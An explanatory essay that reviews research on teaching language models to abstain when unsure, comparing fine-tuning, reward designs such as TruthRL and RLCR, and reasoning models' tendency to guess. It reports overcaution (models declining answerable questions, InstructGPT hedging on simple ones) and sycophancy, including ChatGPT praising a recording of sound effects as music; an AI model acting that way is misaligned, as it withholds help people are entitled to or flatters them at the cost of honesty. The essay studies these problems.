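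An and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They trained two newer models on trivia using a version of R-Tuning that replaces the answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know". They compared this with prompting the model to abstain when uncertain. Their reliability score, out of 100, combines how well a model answers the questions it knew before training with how well it abstains on the rest.

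| Test questions | Llama 3 8B, prompt | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3 8B, prompt | Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 48.8 | 74.4 | 63.2 | 75.0 |
| Search queries | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Science exams | 10.4 | 63.5 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot on trivia, but on most other questions it did little better than the prompt. The exception was Llama 3 on science exams, where the prompt almost never led it to abstain correctly. On search queries, fine-tuning raised Llama 3's abstention score from 56.3 to 78.1 but lowered its answering score from 61.4 to 47.0, so the two changes cancelled out. Removing doubtful labels raised Llama 3's reliability to 64.0 on search queries and 30.7 on SimpleQA, which suggests that label noise explains some of the poor generalisation. The gains for Qwen3 were smaller.

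Other recent work supports the survey's concern. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning transfers poorly between domains. Even the leading models of the time struggled to abstain appropriately on most of the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* (2025). That benchmark tested finished models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of honest samples.

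The worst case of a model declining questions it could have answered appears in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that lets models use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. A 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to abstain by a method called Trust-Align, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. It abstained on 395 answerable questions, of which the original model answered about 170 (43.2%) correctly. Abstain-R1, which learned to abstain through reinforcement learning, also abstained better but attempted fewer questions, though it still tried at least 78.7% of the answerable ones.

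## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to admit what it does not know?

Before adding "I don't know" answers to a fine-tuning dataset, somebody has to work out what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because it scores the model's own responses and so seems to avoid this step. If the model never learned where the village of Benedict is, most of its guesses will be wrong and score badly, so "I don't know" will score higher than guessing. But when asked who founded Science of Mind, a model that learned the answer will score best by saying "Ernest Holmes".

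Zhang and colleagues call this honesty-oriented RL. They expect it to work better on unfamiliar questions than training on honest samples, because the model explores its own knowledge boundary. They also expect it to need less human annotation, but they cite no experiment for either advantage.

The idea comes from Schulman (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at Berkeley. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman proposed that fine-tuning examples would show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and reinforcement learning would teach it when to do so. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains why the fine-tuning matters. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that never writes "I don't know" can't learn that this answer scores better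 than a wrong guess. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised training on such answers.

### When a guess is worth making

Zhang and colleagues take this example of a reward from Schulman's talk:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | +1 |
| Hedged and right | +0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −2 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 |

A hedged response gives an answer in a hesitant tone, such as "I think it was Dulce, but I'm not certain". If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average rewards are

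confident: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

hedged: 0.5p − 2(1 − p) = 2.5p − 2

If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, a confident answer and a hedged one both earn an average reward of zero at p = 0.8. At p = 0.9, the confident answer earns 0.5 on average and the hedged one 0.25. At p = 0.6, they earn −1 and −0.5, so "I don't know", which earns zero, is better than both. The average reward for a confident answer is always twice that for a hedged one, so hedging is never strictly the best choice. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as a way to encourage models to express uncertainty, but a model that maximised it perfectly would either answer confidently or decline to answer.

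Reducing the penalty for a hedged wrong answer from 2 to 1 would fix this. Hedging would then earn 1.5p − 1 on average, which is above zero when p exceeds 2/3 and above the reward for a confident answer when p is below 6/7. Hedging would therefore be best when p is between about 0.67 and 0.86. The numbers are only an example, but a sensible-looking reward can easily encourage the wrong behaviour.

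Kalai and colleagues, who proved the lower limit on errors after pretraining, give a general rule for setting the penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t.

| Scoring | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
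| Accuracy alone | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL (described below) | 1 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| Schulman's example, confident answers | 4 | 80% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 9 | 90% |

Their paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for benchmarks, with the threshold stated in each question's instructions. A single model could then guess freely when the threshold is low and hold back when it is high. If the instructions omit the threshold, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth may give some. Training a model with Schulman's reward would therefore probably lower its scores on most of them.

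### What OpenAI's early results measured

Zhang and colleagues cite several OpenAI projects to support their case for reinforcement learning. They write that OpenAI trained GPT-4's reward model on synthetic hallucination data, which raised GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% to 60%.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is broadly consistent with this. OpenAI had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in a response and rewrite the response without them, then used pairs of original and rewritten responses to train the reward model. But OpenAI also collected responses that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, and the report credits the gain on TruthfulQA to its measures against hallucination as a whole, so it is unclear how much the synthetic data contributed. The gain was measured in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format, which has no "I don't know" option. But on a set of exam questions, GPT-4's confidence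 matched its accuracy less closely after this stage of training than before.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made up information in 21% of its responses on tasks such as summarisation, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These tasks supply the facts, so the errors are conflicts with the input and are little evidence of whether a model can detect the limits of its own knowledge. The results also don't favour reinforcement learning over SFT. A reader who commented on Goldberg's essay pointed out that InstructGPT hallucinated less when trained only with SFT than when RLHF was added. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and that the gap was small.

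The survey's other example is a 2023 study of mathematical reasoning by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. They trained a reward model on human ratings of each step in a solution, then used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. Scoring each step can catch a false step that still leads to the right answer. However, Lightman and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

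None of these projects tested a reward for abstention.

### A direct test against fine-tuning

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison in *TruthRL*. (The lead author, Zhepei Wei, is not the Wei who led the work on SimpleQA.) Their reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model gives two responses, "I don't know" and a wrong name. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, both score −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong name scores −1. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong name less likely.

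Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models with the "I don't know" version of R-Tuning, counting a training question as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts. The table gives average percentages across the four question sets when the models had no documents to consult.

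| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| RL, accuracy alone | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

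The Llama results are good evidence for the survey's preference. R-Tuning and the three-way reward led the model to abstain about equally often, but reinforcement learning made it much better at choosing when to abstain. Compared with the released model, it gave only about one fewer right answer per 100 questions after reinforcement learning, but twelve fewer after R-Tuning. For Qwen, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer wrong answers but only about half as many right ones.

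Both models abstained on about 15% of questions before this training, so the algorithm had some abstentions to reward. The experiment therefore doesn't test Goldberg's worry about a model that never abstains.

The evidence on unfamiliar questions is less consistent. On a set of search queries not used in training, Llama got 43.8% right and 30.9% wrong with the three-way reward, compared with 25.9% right and 42.5% wrong with R-Tuning. But Qwen scored about a point higher with R-Tuning on two of the three unfamiliar sets, using Wei and colleagues' summary score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. All of the sets consist of factual questions with short answers, so this is an undemanding test of generalisation.

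Wei and colleagues ran further experiments with Llama, now supplied with retrieved documents, that help explain why the method works. In one, they gave an extra reward for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times, and the summary score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Adding information about the knowledge boundary to the training brought no benefit, as Zhang and colleagues would have predicted. In another, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses. The model then answered 51.1% of questions wrongly, compared with 18.8% when it learned from its own fresh attempts.

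The paper's headline result also comes from Llama with retrieved documents. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. The "28.9%" reduction in the abstract is the drop in wrong answers in percentage points.

The method removes the need to label what a model knows, but it still needs a correct answer for every training question and a reliable way to check responses against it. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that did the checking with software that looked for matching text, the software rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the model learned to abstain on almost everything. On CRAG, it got 3.6% of questions wrong and practically none right.

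Its benefits may also be smaller in stronger models. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the share of wrong answers dropped from 45.4% to 16.2% in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and from 27.1% to 18.2% in one with 32 billion.

### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A developer who uses a three-way reward has to choose one threshold for everybody. Another approach is to have the model state how confident it is and let the user decide what to trust. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method of this kind called RLCR, which Mehul Damani, a PhD student at MIT, developed with colleagues. It adds a Brier score to the reward, a standard measure of the gap between stated confidence and the outcome:

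reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For example, if the model has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 when it states 30% confidence and −0.27 when it states 90%.

With an honest statement of confidence the average reward is p², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But p² is never negative, so even a wild guess is worth making as long as the model labels it as one. RLCR therefore doesn't teach the model to abstain. It may still give a false name marked "10% confident", although a user or a piece of software can easily discard it.

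### When the score comes from human approval

TruthRL's questions have short answers that a checker can compare with an answer key. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so for those developers rely on a reward model trained on human preferences.

Schulman saw several difficulties with this, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no useful signal of how much better. A reward like the one in Schulman's table needs that information, because the gap between 0 and −4 discourages weak guesses. Long responses are also rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. A program might have one error in 100 lines, and the person rating it may not have the information to find it.

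The reward model can also be wrong about the facts. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How* (2024) treats these reward model hallucinations as a central obstacle to using reinforcement learning for long responses, and develops a training method to address them. The experiments include biographies and the plots of books and films.

Rewarding human approval also produces sycophancy, which Zhang and colleagues list among the drawbacks of RLHF. Schulman similarly said that the training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Uncertainty may make sycophancy worse. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Almeida described a social-media post in which somebody sent ChatGPT a recording of fart sound effects and asked for feedback on their music. ChatGPT treated it as an eerie atmospheric piece. Almeida argued that a model that doesn't know the answer can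 favour whatever seems most likely to please.

This is only an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. The problem is specific to using approval as the reward, though. Reinforcement learning that scores responses against an answer key does not reward flattery.

### Too much caution

The other drawback that Zhang and colleagues discuss is over-conservatism. In their example, from July 2023, a user asked ChatGPT to introduce the film *The Only Thing*, also known as *Four Flaming Days*. ChatGPT described a "captivating drama film" about a young woman called Emily, who returns to her hometown and faces a disaster over four days. When the user then asked for the film's genre, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't aware of any film with either title. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to give an answer that ChatGPT already knew.

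The film exists, but its plot is quite different. *The Only Thing* is a silent romantic drama that Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released in 1925, and *Four Flaming Days* was its working title. An Englishman visits a Balkan kingdom, falls in love with a princess who is about to marry its elderly king, and escapes with her during a revolution.

ChatGPT had evidently invented Emily and her hometown, perhaps taking the four days from the title. "Drama" was correct, but it was also a safe guess from the title. The second reply contradicted the first and was wrong if it meant that no such film exists, but it probably described ChatGPT's knowledge more accurately. The conversation is a better example of hallucination than of over-conservatism.

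OpenAI's researchers noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions with a clear answer. They suspected this was partly because they had told human raters to reward humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

Some over-conservatism also results from the reward's confidence threshold, not from a fault in training. Under Schulman's reward, a model with a 75% chance of being right should decline to answer. If it declines 100 such questions, it withholds about 75 right answers to avoid about 25 wrong ones. That may be sensible for questions about drug doses, but it would irritate people asking trivia questions.

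### Reasoning models and the return of guessing

Since the survey's first version, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning. Usually, the model works through a problem at length and earns a reward only if its final answer is right. By the arithmetic above, this sets the threshold at zero, so any guess is worth making. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama for accuracy alone, it stopped abstaining altogether.

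Tests of larger models suggest a similar pattern. *AbstentionBench* found that training for reasoning reduced models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

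Reasoning models don't have to guess this much. In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it looks slightly worse on accuracy alone. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what reward produced the change, so the change can't be credited to honesty-oriented RL. Even the newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, which is below the break-even point of both TruthRL's reward and Schulman's. Under either reward, it would have scored higher on this test by declining every question.
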